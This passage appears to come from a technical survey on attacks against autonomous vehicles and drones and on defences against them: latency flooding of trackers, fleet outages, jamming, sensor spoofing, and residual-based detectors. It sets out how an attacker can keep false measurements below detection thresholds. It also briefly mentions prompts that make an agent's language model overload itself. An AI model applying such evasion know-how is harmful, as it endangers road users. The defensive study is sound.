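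Recent tests weaken the argument that NMS in particular is vulnerable. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, examined four published attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO camera detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or model sizes. On graphics cards, NMS stayed within time limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds even with the largest number of boxes the models can produce. On ordinary processors, NMS could exceed those limits, and with one older version it took up to 2 seconds.

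Some newer detectors don't use NMS, but attackers can slow the tracker instead. An attack called TrackFlood increased tracking time while leaving detection time unchanged. When the attack changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, total time with one common tracker rose by no more than 47 percent, and the system missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. When changes of up to 32 levels were allowed, total time with another tracker rose more than 13-fold, and the system missed every deadline.

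For a vehicle with a graphics card and a recent detector, the tracker is thus a more serious concern than NMS. CP-Freezer can cause delays of several seconds, but the attacker must control a vehicle whose data others accept, and the attack does not affect a fleet that shares no perception data.

### Caps on the number of objects

The most direct defence is to limit how much work enters a slow step. A popular YOLO program keeps at most 300 detections by default, but it applies this cap after NMS, so the cap does not make NMS any faster. It does reduce the number of new objects that reach the tracker in each frame, though phantoms can still accumulate in the tracker's memory.

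Gu and colleagues' TrackShield defence caps the number of objects that enter each matching stage of the tracker at a level that ordinary scenes rarely exceed. In the Jetson test, these caps alone cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds. With two further measures, which restrict new tracks and delete likely phantoms, tracking time fell to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of 50-millisecond deadlines missed fell from 100 to 0.7 percent.

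The defence added about 1 millisecond per frame. It did not restore tracking accuracy during the attack, and its strictest setting reduced a standard accuracy score from 57 to 15 even without an attack. With a different tracker, an unprotected step that runs before the limits apply still took 10.85 seconds.

A cap can make the system miss real objects, for example when a street outside a school contains more people than the designer allowed for. If the program keeps the detections with the highest confidence, a clear phantom can also displace a half-hidden cyclist. In the TrackFlood tests, the cap that almost eliminated the delay for one detector admitted only 42 percent of the detections in unaltered scenes. For cooperative perception, Wang and colleagues found that even a cap below the usual 1,000 proposals left latency up to 20 times higher and increased the risk of missing real vehicles.

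The example fleet reserves half of the places on its detection list for detections near the planned path, whatever their confidence. Since an attacker can put phantoms there too, the vehicle also treats a full list as an alarm and slows down.

The equivalent attack on a software agent is a text that makes its language model write thousands of extra words of reasoning or call other programs repeatedly. A hard limit on output length works well against the extra reasoning because each additional token takes another step of computation. An instruction to be brief doesn't guarantee that the output will stay short. A hard limit may cut off a difficult but legitimate task, and the agent needs a separate limit on the number of calls.

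### Time budgets and a simpler backup

A time budget limits the delay, whatever its cause. The example vehicle gives its main perception pipeline 80 milliseconds. If the pipeline has not finished by then, the planner uses the result of a simpler detector that runs in parallel on another processor. This backup divides the area ahead into a fixed grid and marks the cells from which radar or lidar receives an echo. Its running time depends on the grid's size and the maximum number of echoes, not on how many objects the scene seems to contain.

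The backup needs its own processor and testing. It cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cardboard box or predict where either will go, and it may miss a low or poorly reflecting object. The vehicle therefore relies on it only briefly at full speed. After three late results in a row from the main pipeline, during which the vehicle travels 4.5 metres, the vehicle slows to 5 metres a second. If the pipeline has not recovered after another 10 seconds, the vehicle enters its minimal risk condition.

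An attacker could exploit this response to halt vehicles, as with stops triggered by suspicious sensor readings. Gu and colleagues warn that a safety fallback can become a target. A budget can also hide a failure if a program stops partway and returns only the objects it has found so far, because the planner may treat the road as empty where objects are missing from the list. The program must mark such a list as incomplete.

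### Separate processors and watchdogs

An overloaded perception program can slow other programs that share its processor or memory. The example vehicle therefore runs braking, steering and the backup detector on a separate computer with its own memory and power supply. This keeps the brakes responsive, but the object list can still arrive late. The second computer also adds weight, uses energy and needs security updates for 15 years.

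A watchdog is a timer that checks for a regular signal from a program. If the signal does not arrive, the watchdog restarts the program or starts a fallback. It uses few resources, but it must run on a separate clock that the monitored software cannot change.

Many watchdogs check only that a program is still running, so they miss one that is running too slowly. The example vehicle's watchdog checks the age of the latest completed object list. If the age limit is too short, harmless delays cause restarts, during which the vehicle has no main perception. The watchdog therefore switches to the backup first and restarts the main program only once the vehicle is stationary.

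### Trusted hardware that guarantees processor time

The defences described so far assume that the attacker controls the input. An attacker who has taken over the operating system can slow down the processor or refuse to run a safety program. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. These environments usually protect confidentiality and integrity but do not guarantee that the programs inside them run on time.

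*RT-TEE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) added that guarantee for ARM processors. The design needs three hardware features: control over access to all devices, a protected timer that can interrupt untrusted software, and a clock that nobody can alter. A small trusted scheduler divides processor time between the protected and ordinary areas, and a second one orders the tasks inside the protected area. The ordinary operating system's complex scheduler can remain untrusted. Two monitors limit which device settings a program can change and how long it can occupy a device, so a compromised program cannot block a sensor or motor indefinitely.

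Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demo*, demonstrated an attack on a simulated drone that was estimating its position from recorded flight data. The attacker controlled the drone's ordinary operating system and halved the processor's speed. With a conventional trusted environment, the estimated path deviated by more than 3 metres, enough for the drone to hit machinery in the hall. RT-TEE rejected the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

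Trusted execution environments take processing time and restrict the choice of hardware. Göttel, Ménétrey and colleagues write that the overhead of these environments still limits their use in real-time systems. *FC-TEE* describes a lighter design for inexpensive drones and reports an average additional overhead of 2.7 percent on a real quadrotor.

RT-TEE also cannot make an overloaded tracker finish on time. It guarantees a share of the processor, but phantom objects can create more work than that share can handle. The example fleet uses RT-TEE for the braking controller and the backup detector, because its engineers can establish their longest running times, and leaves the main pipeline outside.

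### Deadline settings in the middleware

ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, includes middleware that carries messages between a vehicle's programs. Its deadline setting specifies the longest acceptable gap between two messages, and its lifespan setting specifies how long a message stays valid. Both add little overhead, but a missed deadline only produces a notification, which the receiving program must still handle. If the settings are too strict, normal variation in timing triggers alarms or causes usable data to be discarded.

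Neither setting measures the full delay. A pipeline that works on several frames at once could deliver a list every 100 milliseconds, with each list describing the street 3 seconds earlier. The gaps between lists would meet the deadline, and the lifespan would start only when the pipeline published each list. In the example fleet, every object list therefore carries the time of its sensor measurements, and the planner rejects any list older than 100 milliseconds. This check requires all the vehicle's computers to agree on the time to within a few milliseconds.

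## Staying safe when links, cloud services or remote staff fail

A vehicle can halt because something outside it has failed, even when its onboard systems meet every deadline. The example fleet depends on at least six outside services.

| Outside service | What a vehicle loses without it | Vehicles affected at once | Substitute on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Contact with servers and staff | All in the area | Stored route and map |
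| Cloud servers | New orders, map changes, fleet coordination | All 500 | Stored route and map |
| Remote staff | Answers to questions | All that ask | The vehicle's own driving rules |
| Satellite navigation | Absolute position and exact time | All in the area | Wheel sensors, lidar and map, internal clock |
| Traffic signals | A clear right of way | All in the district | The rule for a four-way stop |
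| Mains electricity | Charging | All that use the depot | Battery reserve |

Several systems can fail together. A blackout turns off the signals and chargers, and later the mobile masts when their batteries run down. A contract with a second network adds little if both networks use the same mast. The cloud failures listed by Ali and colleagues include misconfigured services and stolen credentials, which can change how a machine behaves while every link is working.

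### Why average availability hides fleet-wide failures

Engineers usually calculate availability as

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Suppose each vehicle breaks down after 999 hours of driving on average and takes one hour to repair. Availability is 99.9 percent. If the breakdowns are independent, on average half a vehicle is out of service, and the chance that ten are out at a given moment is below one in a billion.

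Now suppose the vehicles never break down but cannot drive without a cloud service that fails just as often and for just as long. The formula again gives 99.9 percent, but all 500 vehicles stop at the same time three or four times a year.

Repair time also rises when many vehicles fail at once. If ten technicians each need an hour to restart a stranded vehicle, they need 50 hours to restart 500, and the average vehicle is out for 25.5 hours instead of one. The formula also counts a vehicle stuck on a bridge the same as one parked at the depot. The example operator therefore also requires that no single outside failure leave more than ten vehicles standing in traffic, and that staff clear those vehicles within 15 minutes.

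### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of its San Francisco customers, or 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went dark along major roads, where Waymo was running driverless taxis.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a vehicle asked remote staff to confirm its choice before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited in the road for an answer. Fortune describes some that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve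 around them.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

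Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage, but accepts that its delays added to it. During the evening it paused the service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), dated three days later, reports that Waymo announced an update that gives vehicles information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

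At a public hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. The city described one response that took almost an hour. Waymo had since adjusted its driving software, given hotline dispatchers more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each vehicle, or when it would increase its capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot judge whether a similar surge would have the same result.

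### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that at 8:57 p.m. police in Wuhan began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking roads. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic officer put the number affected at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026). Some were stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other cars had rear-ended some of the taxis.

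A passenger interviewed for Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes when his taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls, and after about half an hour he heard a recorded message that the cause was a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The taxi left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, which suggests that it had been able to drive all along.

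Police said they suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the vehicles had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. By July the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) was presenting the lost connection as fact. Its *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says that losing the connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which stopped the vehicles where they were.

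Baidu has not confirmed this account. On its May earnings call, chief executive Robin Li spoke only of "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" (Baidu, *Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company had not disclosed the cause or its fixes by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although the city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings. A lost connection is the most plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is an expert's inference and what passengers heard that night.

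The stoppage also affected competitors. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that China suspended new licences for cars that drive without a human in most conditions, including those of Pony AI and WeRide. The authorisations were in force again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Passengers could book Apollo Go taxis in a few outer districts of Wuhan from August, but in late November 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the company was running road tests in one of those districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

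### What an attacker could cause

Neither stoppage was an attack, but an attacker could create the same conditions without touching a vehicle. In San Francisco, staff time ran short, and an attacker could cause the same shortage by confusing many vehicles at once, for example by disabling a district's traffic signals. In Wuhan, if the press account is correct, losing one connection was enough to stop the vehicles. An attacker could cut off a cloud service by flooding it with network traffic or breaking into it, and could time this for when the city needs its roads clear.

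In the threat analysis for the example fleet, the roadside jammer had a moderate impact because it reached only a few vehicles. An attack on the cloud service would reach all 500, and the delayed ambulance in San Francisco shows that vehicles stopped in traffic can endanger people who have nothing to do with the fleet. The impact of a cloud attack is therefore at least major, and with high feasibility the risk is at least 4 instead of 3.

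### How five staff fall behind

On an ordinary day, each vehicle in the example fleet sends three help requests in 10 hours, so the fleet sends 150 an hour. Five staff who take 30 seconds per request can answer 600 an hour, so they are busy a quarter of the time.

During a blackout, each moving vehicle asks six times an hour. At first, 500 moving vehicles send requests at a rate of 3,000 an hour, five times what the staff can handle. Vehicles that are waiting for an answer send no new requests, so the rate falls as the queue grows. With M vehicles moving, the two rates balance when

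6M = 600, so M = 100

The other 400 vehicles are waiting. The staff release 600 an hour, so each vehicle waits 400/600 of an hour, or about 40 minutes. The queue forms quickly, with roughly 250 vehicles stopped after 10 minutes.

| Change | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| Ten staff instead of five | 200 | 300 | 15 minutes |
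| Half as many requests per vehicle | 200 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Answers take 60 seconds instead of 30 | 50 | 450 | 90 minutes |

A blackout probably produces harder questions, which worsen the queue, as the last row shows. To prevent a lasting queue, the operator would need more than 25 staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. It can instead reduce requests to below 1.2 per vehicle per hour.

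### Fewer requests

The most effective measure is to let the vehicle act on its own rule where it has one. At a dark signal, a vehicle with a clear view of all approaches can take its turn without asking staff to confirm. This removes a human check that Waymo introduced to catch mistakes. The operator can measure how much the check catches by counting how often staff overrule the vehicle's proposal. If they do so at one dark junction in 1,000, the checks delay 999 vehicles to correct one, though this may still be worthwhile if that vehicle would have hit somebody. The example operator drops the check only where a mistake would make the vehicle lose its turn or brake early, and keeps it for junctions with a blocked view.

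It also rations the remaining requests. One of the five staff handles only calls from police, firefighters and ambulance crews, so the other four can answer 480 vehicle requests an hour. In a surge, each vehicle may send one routine request every 90 minutes, which limits the fleet to 333 an hour. A vehicle that has used its request takes another route or parks. Requests from vehicles blocking a junction go to the front of the queue and do not count towards the limit.

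When several vehicles send requests about the same junction, staff give one answer to all of them, and each vehicle still checks for cross traffic itself. A vehicle withdraws its request if the obstacle disappears.

Outage notices like Waymo's reduce requests further, but attackers could forge one to make vehicles treat a working red light as dead. The example vehicles accept only signed notices, and they apply the four-way rule only if their cameras also detect a dark signal.

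### A safe place to stop

A minimal risk condition reduces risk only if the vehicle stops in a suitable place. A stop in a fast lane obstructs traffic and can leave passengers with no safe way out. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stops as a protective response to a self-check. Zhu disagreed, saying the vehicles should ideally have pulled over.

Zhu's position is stronger if only the connection has failed, because losing a radio link doesn't impair the vehicle's sensors or steering. An immediate stop can be right for a vehicle with faulty brakes or failed sensors, which may hit something on its way to the kerb.

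The example vehicles therefore store a map of parking bays, wide shoulders and side streets, and the planner always keeps at least one within reach. A vehicle does not enter a junction, tunnel or bridge unless its planner predicts it can leave at the other end without help. At 5 metres a second, it reaches a bay 300 metres away in one minute. Each vehicle must store these rules on board, because one that has lost its link cannot receive an order to pull over like the one Waymo sent. It also cannot receive temporary no-entry zones around emergency scenes, so it has to recognise flashing lights and keep clear by itself.

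Other systems need different safe states. A drone uses its battery even while hovering, so it must keep enough charge to reach a landing place. A software agent that loses contact with the person who approves its payments should pause between transactions so that none is left half finished.

### Falling back in stages

The example vehicle responds according to how long a connection is lost, because it can't detect whether the cause is a tunnel, a network fault or an attack.

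| Time without a link | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | Drive normally with the stored route and map |
| 10 seconds to 3 minutes | Continue, but avoid junctions where vehicles often need help |
| 3 to 15 minutes | Suspend the delivery and drive to a stored parking place |
| Over 15 minutes | Stop at the best place within reach, off the carriageway if possible |

Each vehicle's rules for doubtful sensor data apply at every stage. When the link returns, each of the 500 vehicles waits a random time of up to 10 minutes before reconnecting, unless it needs urgent help. This keeps the average below one reconnection a second. If all the vehicles reconnected at once, they could overload the newly recovered service.

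However, the operator cannot supervise a vehicle that drives on without a link, for example by warning it of a newly closed road or withdrawing a faulty software version. The example operator therefore limits the whole sequence to 15 minutes instead of letting vehicles finish their rounds.

China is preparing to make local control compulsory. According to 凤凰网, a mandatory national standard for automated driving, whose draft for approval was complete on 16 June 2026, covers unstable communication and failed remote assistance. In either case, the onboard system must carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself and may not leave the problem to remote staff. The effect of this rule depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. If the press account of Wuhan is correct, the vehicles there also acted by themselves when they stopped. A useful test would disconnect a vehicle on an elevated road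 and check where it comes to rest. Ali and colleagues list the certification of fallback systems among the unsolved research problems.

### Jamming of radio links and satellite navigation

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver uses. It does not read or alter messages, so encryption and signatures do not help against it. Its effect weakens with distance, and hills and buildings limit its range further.

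The example vehicle's best response to a jammed radio link is usually to keep driving. If the jammer has a range of 500 metres, the vehicle crosses the whole jammed area in 67 seconds at 15 metres a second, well before the 3-minute stage begins. If it stops as soon as it loses contact, it stays inside the jammed area, where nobody can reach it by radio. A second link on another frequency band helps against a simple jammer but not against one that covers both bands.

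Satellite navigation is easier to jam, because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals arrive with less than a trillionth of a milliwatt of power. When the signal is jammed, the vehicle estimates its movement from wheel and motion sensors. An error of 1 percent in measured distance puts it 9 metres off after a minute at full speed, enough to miss a turning. It therefore also compares lidar and camera data with its stored map, which works well between buildings but poorly on an open road or in heavy snow. A drone over water has few landmarks and may have to turn back or land. A jammed receiver reports that it has no position, but one that picks up a false satellite signal gives no such warning.

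The vehicle also loses its source of exact time. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 0.72 seconds in a 10-hour day. The onboard computers can still keep their clocks synchronised with each other, so they can calculate the age of an object list. The age of a message from outside is harder to determine, so the time limit on a remote approval has to allow for the drift.

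### Control when messages are late or missing

The example vehicles steer and brake locally, so losing a link does not interrupt steering or braking. Other systems, such as convoys and robots guided by a central computer, send control data by radio. Their controllers can tolerate lost messages up to a limit.

The lane example from the first section shows why that limit needs two parts. Suppose a remote server sends the steering corrections. Each message that arrives removes a tenth of the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, and each cycle without one lets the offset grow by 2 percent. Over 100 cycles with L losses, the offset changes by a factor of

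1.02ᴸ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᴸ

This factor stays below 1 for up to 84 losses, so the vehicle returns towards the centre even when most messages are lost. But if the 84 losses come in a row, an offset of 20 centimetres first grows to more than a metre. The offset stays under 40 centimetres only if the gap is no longer than 35 cycles, or 3.5 seconds. The designer has to limit both the share of lost messages and the longest gap, and no controller setting helps against continuous jamming.

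A predictive buffer can bridge longer gaps. The sender includes planned future steps in each message, and the receiver uses them in turn if the next message is late. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (Gupta, Ard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a real electric car on a 230-metre lane. The car followed a simulated vehicle that repeatedly sped up and slowed down, and a roadside unit relayed radio messages describing that vehicle's movements to the car.

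The attack they modelled floods the roadside unit with false traffic from a compromised network, so that genuine messages arrive late. They first measured the delays on real radio equipment, where most were between 0.1 and 2 seconds, and then reproduced them under controlled conditions. They tested each of three controllers in 13 attack scenarios with two vehicles and 13 with three.

The basic controller received only the leader's current position, speed and acceleration, and assumed that the acceleration would continue. Another received the leader's plan for the next 16 seconds, as 32 points half a second apart. The last one also read the time stamp and skipped any points that were already out of date, which would be four points with a delay of 2 seconds. If the plan ran out, it assumed that the leader had stopped.

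| Controller | Trials with a crash | Largest increase in speed error | Largest increase in control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current status only | 7 with two vehicles, 7 with three | 92.9% | 101.6% |
| Shared plan | None | 4.8% | 76.0% |
| Shared plan with delay correction | None | 1.3% | 109.4% |

The crashes occurred at delays above about one second. Sharing the plan prevented them and used little bandwidth, since each message was 272 bytes long and the car received 20 a second. The delay correction produced the smallest speed error, but it made the car brake and accelerate harder because it prioritized keeping the car's distance.

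These results show the danger of relying on the link alone. The vehicle ahead existed only in the simulator, so the real car's sensors could not detect it. A car with working radar would detect a leader braking even if every message came late. The leader also followed a fixed speed profile, whereas a real driver or vehicle may brake suddenly for a child and make the plan it has just sent useless. Gupta and colleagues did not test emergency braking, lane changes, junctions, complete loss of communication or radio jamming. Vehicles in a convoy that uses shared plans therefore still need their own distance sensors and enough space to stop when a plan is wrong.

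## Checking that sensor data are true

A vehicle that has lost its communication links has to rely on its own sensors, whose data can arrive on time and unaltered but still be false. For example, if somebody projects a false lane line onto the road, a camera that signs its images with a private key will record the line and sign the image. The signature will be valid, but it can't show whether the line is paint or light. To find out, the vehicle has to compare the image with earlier measurements, the laws of motion, a map or data from another sensor.

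### False signals, altered scenes and false reports

Some attackers send false signals to a sensor. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes false satellite signals that make a stationary vehicle appear to move or a moving one appear to stand still. It also describes an attack that conventional detectors often miss, which shifts the reported position in many small steps in the same direction.

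Radar and lidar calculate distance from the time an echo takes to return. A false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late puts an object 15 metres too far away, and other laser signals can hide a real object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle and keeps a laser aimed at its lidar. They designed their attack to hide objects even from newer lidars that mark their own pulses. They ran the full-vehicle test of this attack at night on a private road, at 5 km/h with a human driver. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a real-world attack on a robot that used lidar to work out its position during a long journey.

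Other attackers alter the scene rather than the sensor's signals. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car system in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested several commercial systems and found that some attacks always worked against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it in later images has little effect. Mirrors can deceive lidar in a similar way, though the real-vehicle tests in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) covered only low speeds and clear, dry weather.

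Where vehicles share what they perceive, an attacker who controls one of them can also send false reports to the others. (Altered training data and instructions hidden in text are attacks on the software and its models, and need different defences.)

### Several attacks on one small vehicle

Nguyen, Lee and Husain compared attacks on two small research vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026). They took their measurements on the more powerful one, a robot that follows a track using a single camera. A neural network picks a target point in each image, and the controller steers towards it. They tested each attack in 10 trials, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack.

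| Attack | Where it acts | Mean steering deviation | Change in processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.018 | |
| Projected lane lines | On the road | 0.274 | −6.5% |
| Synthetic images | Between camera and image processing | 0.342 | +9.0% |
| Pixel changes in one step | Just before the neural network | 0.272 | +23.8% |
| Pixel changes in ten steps | Just before the neural network | 0.419 | +3,360% |
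| False steering target | After the neural network | 0.723 | +2.1% |
| Dropped images | Between camera and image processing | 0.083 | +25.3% |

The deviation is in the units of the steering command. The synthetic images and the projected lines both had a strong effect on steering, but a signature made inside the camera could expose the images and not the lines. The lines increased the deviation 15-fold without slowing the computer, so a watchdog that checks for late results would not have reacted either. The ten-step attack caused a very long delay because the vehicle's own computer had to calculate the pixel changes.

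Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything, so these figures are not success rates. The robot drove at only 1 to 2 metres a second and had no second type of sensor and no defences. The false steering target had the largest average effect, but its effect also varied the most between trials, and it was the only attack whose effect on steering was not statistically significant.

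### Comparing each measurement with a prediction

The usual test for false measurements is older than driverless vehicles. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse two versions of it. Both start with the same three steps:

1. The estimator uses its last estimate and the last command to predict the next measurement, ŷ.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual, r = y − ŷ.
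3. It converts the residual into a single number, g = rᵀΣ⁻¹r.

Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how large the residuals normally are and how they vary together. Dividing by it makes an error of one metre count for more from a precise sensor than from an imprecise one.

Suppose the example vehicle predicts its position from its wheel and motion sensors and compares it with the satellite position. In normal driving, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres both east-west and north-south, and the two directions are independent. The formula then becomes

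g = (r₁² + r₂²) / 0.25

A residual of half a metre in each direction gives g = 2, which is also the average in normal driving. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that g exceeds a threshold h is e^(−h/2). A threshold of 23 therefore produces about one false alarm per 100,000 cycles.

This single-cycle test, known as the chi-squared test, catches large jumps. A false position 5 metres from the prediction gives g = 100 and raises an alarm immediately. If the attacker keeps the false position 1 metre from the prediction, g averages 6, and the test takes about 25 seconds on average to raise an alarm.

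A cumulative sum finds small, persistent deviations sooner. In each cycle, the vehicle updates

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + gₖ − b)

and raises an alarm when S passes its own threshold. The constant b is an allowance for normal errors. Murguia and Ruths show that it should exceed the number of measured quantities, here two, because otherwise S keeps rising in normal driving until it causes a false alarm. With b = 3 and a threshold of 32, the false alarm rate is about the same as for the single-cycle test. The 1-metre deviation now adds 3 to the sum per cycle on average and triggers an alarm after a little over a second.

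### How far an undetected attacker can move the estimate

An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them. Murguia and Ruths analyse the worst case, in which the attacker knows the estimator and detector completely and can read and replace all the measurements. Such an attacker can cancel the normal errors and choose the residual exactly.

Under the single-cycle test, the attacker can hold g just below 23, which puts the false position 2.4 metres from the prediction in every cycle. Under the cumulative sum, g can't stay above 3 after the first cycle, which limits the distance to 0.87 metres. If the estimator corrects its position by a tenth of each residual, the estimate drifts by 2.4 metres a second in the first case and 0.87 in the second.

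The cumulative sum thus reduces the damage by a factor of √(23/3), or about 2.8, but the reduction depends on the settings. In Murguia and Ruths' simulation of a chemical reactor, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the factor was only 1.28. In practice, an attacker would struggle to learn the current value of S, which depends on past measurements and never leaves the vehicle.

Whether the error has an upper limit depends on the system. A disturbance in the reactor fades by itself, so the error levels off, but nothing similar corrects a vehicle's estimate of its position. Even with the cumulative sum, the estimate could be 8.7 metres off after 10 seconds without triggering an alarm.

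The direction of the residuals can also reveal an attack, because they fall on both sides of zero in normal driving but must stay on one side to produce a steady drift. The detector in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) checks for one-sided residuals, which prevents an attacker from pushing constantly in one direction. An attacker who knows about the check can still push part of the time, so the check mainly slows the drift rather than stopping it. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that detectors commonly use the residual directly, without separately examining how fast it changes or whether that change is accelerating.

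### Physical limits and a second sensor

Comparing measurements with physical limits is the easiest check to add. In one cycle, the example vehicle cannot move more than 1.5 metres, or slow by more than half a metre per second through braking. Any measurement that implies otherwise is false. These limits restrict sudden jumps, but a drift of 9 centimetres per cycle stays well within them.

A second sensor can limit the total error. Suppose the vehicle also finds its position by matching lidar data to its stored map, with an error of up to 0.5 metres, and rejects any satellite position more than 2 metres from the result. A false satellite signal can then move the accepted position no more than 2.5 metres from the true one, however long the attack lasts. That is still enough to put the vehicle in the wrong lane, so the example vehicle steers by lidar and cameras and uses satellite navigation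 only to determine which street it is on.

The limit is weaker where the map helps little and the vehicle has only its wheel and motion sensors to check against. The error from these sensors accumulates, reaching 9 metres after a minute at full speed, and the tolerance has to grow with it to avoid false alarms.

The second sensor must also be difficult to deceive in the same way. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) proposes an attack on vehicles that compare satellite data with their motion sensors. The attacker needs physical access to the vehicle to attach a device with its own motion sensor, which makes the false positions follow the vehicle's real movements. Matching lidar to a map is a better check in this case because it gives an absolute position, while motion sensors detect only changes. *SLAMSpoof* shows that lidar positioning is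 vulnerable too, but the attacker would have to deceive both systems at once and make their errors agree.

The vehicle should compare data from its sensors before combining them. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces attacks from the sensor to the vehicle's movement, lists several lidar attacks that depend on lidar having the most influence on the combined result. The result then follows the false lidar data, so comparing it with those data shows little difference.

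A disagreement between two sensors does not show which is wrong, so the example vehicle uses at least three sources for its position and for nearby objects. The majority can still be wrong, since bright sun blinds cameras and fog weakens lidar. An attacker may wait for such conditions or use the comparison to get a working sensor excluded. Partly for this reason, the vehicle slows down after excluding a sensor, even if the remaining ones agree.

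### An umbrella that attracts drones

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone typically draws a box around the person in the image and tries to keep the box the same size. Without an independent measurement of distance, the drone moves closer if the box shrinks, even if the person has not walked away.

Researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes a drone's tracking software mistake a small part of the pattern for the whole person it is following. If the box that the software draws around the person shrinks to half its proper size, the drone halves its distance to the person. The researchers tested the pattern on three commercial drone models, flying each ten times, without knowing how the drones' software worked.

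The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but it never crashed. The smaller DJI Neo and HoverAir follow at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed in six flights and the HoverAir in eight. Xie and colleagues suspect that these two drones don't check the state of the tracker. Only one of their printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. In separate tests with tracking software whose workings they knew completely, their best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial, but an experimenter moved the drone by hand along the ground.

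The researchers also tested consistency checks on recorded video. One of these, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the tracker's box does not move as a pedestrian's would. It detected 61 percent of the basic attacks, but only 3 percent after the researchers designed the pattern to evade it. PercepGuard uses the same camera images as the tracker, so a consistent deception can fool both. A radar or lidar on the drone would measure the distance directly, and that measurement would not match the shrinking box.

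### False data from a vehicle with a valid key

In cooperative perception, the second sensor may be on someone else's vehicle, so a dishonest participant can influence what the others perceive. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) assumes an attacker who controls one participating vehicle. That vehicle has a valid identity, so its false messages pass every authentication check.

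The attacker slightly shifts the position of a real vehicle in the data it shares. Inventing or removing a vehicle would create a large contradiction, which existing defences check for. Over several frames, the victim's tracker registers the shifts as movement and may predict that a car in the next lane is about to cut in. The attacker needs full knowledge of the perception model but not of the tracking and planning software.

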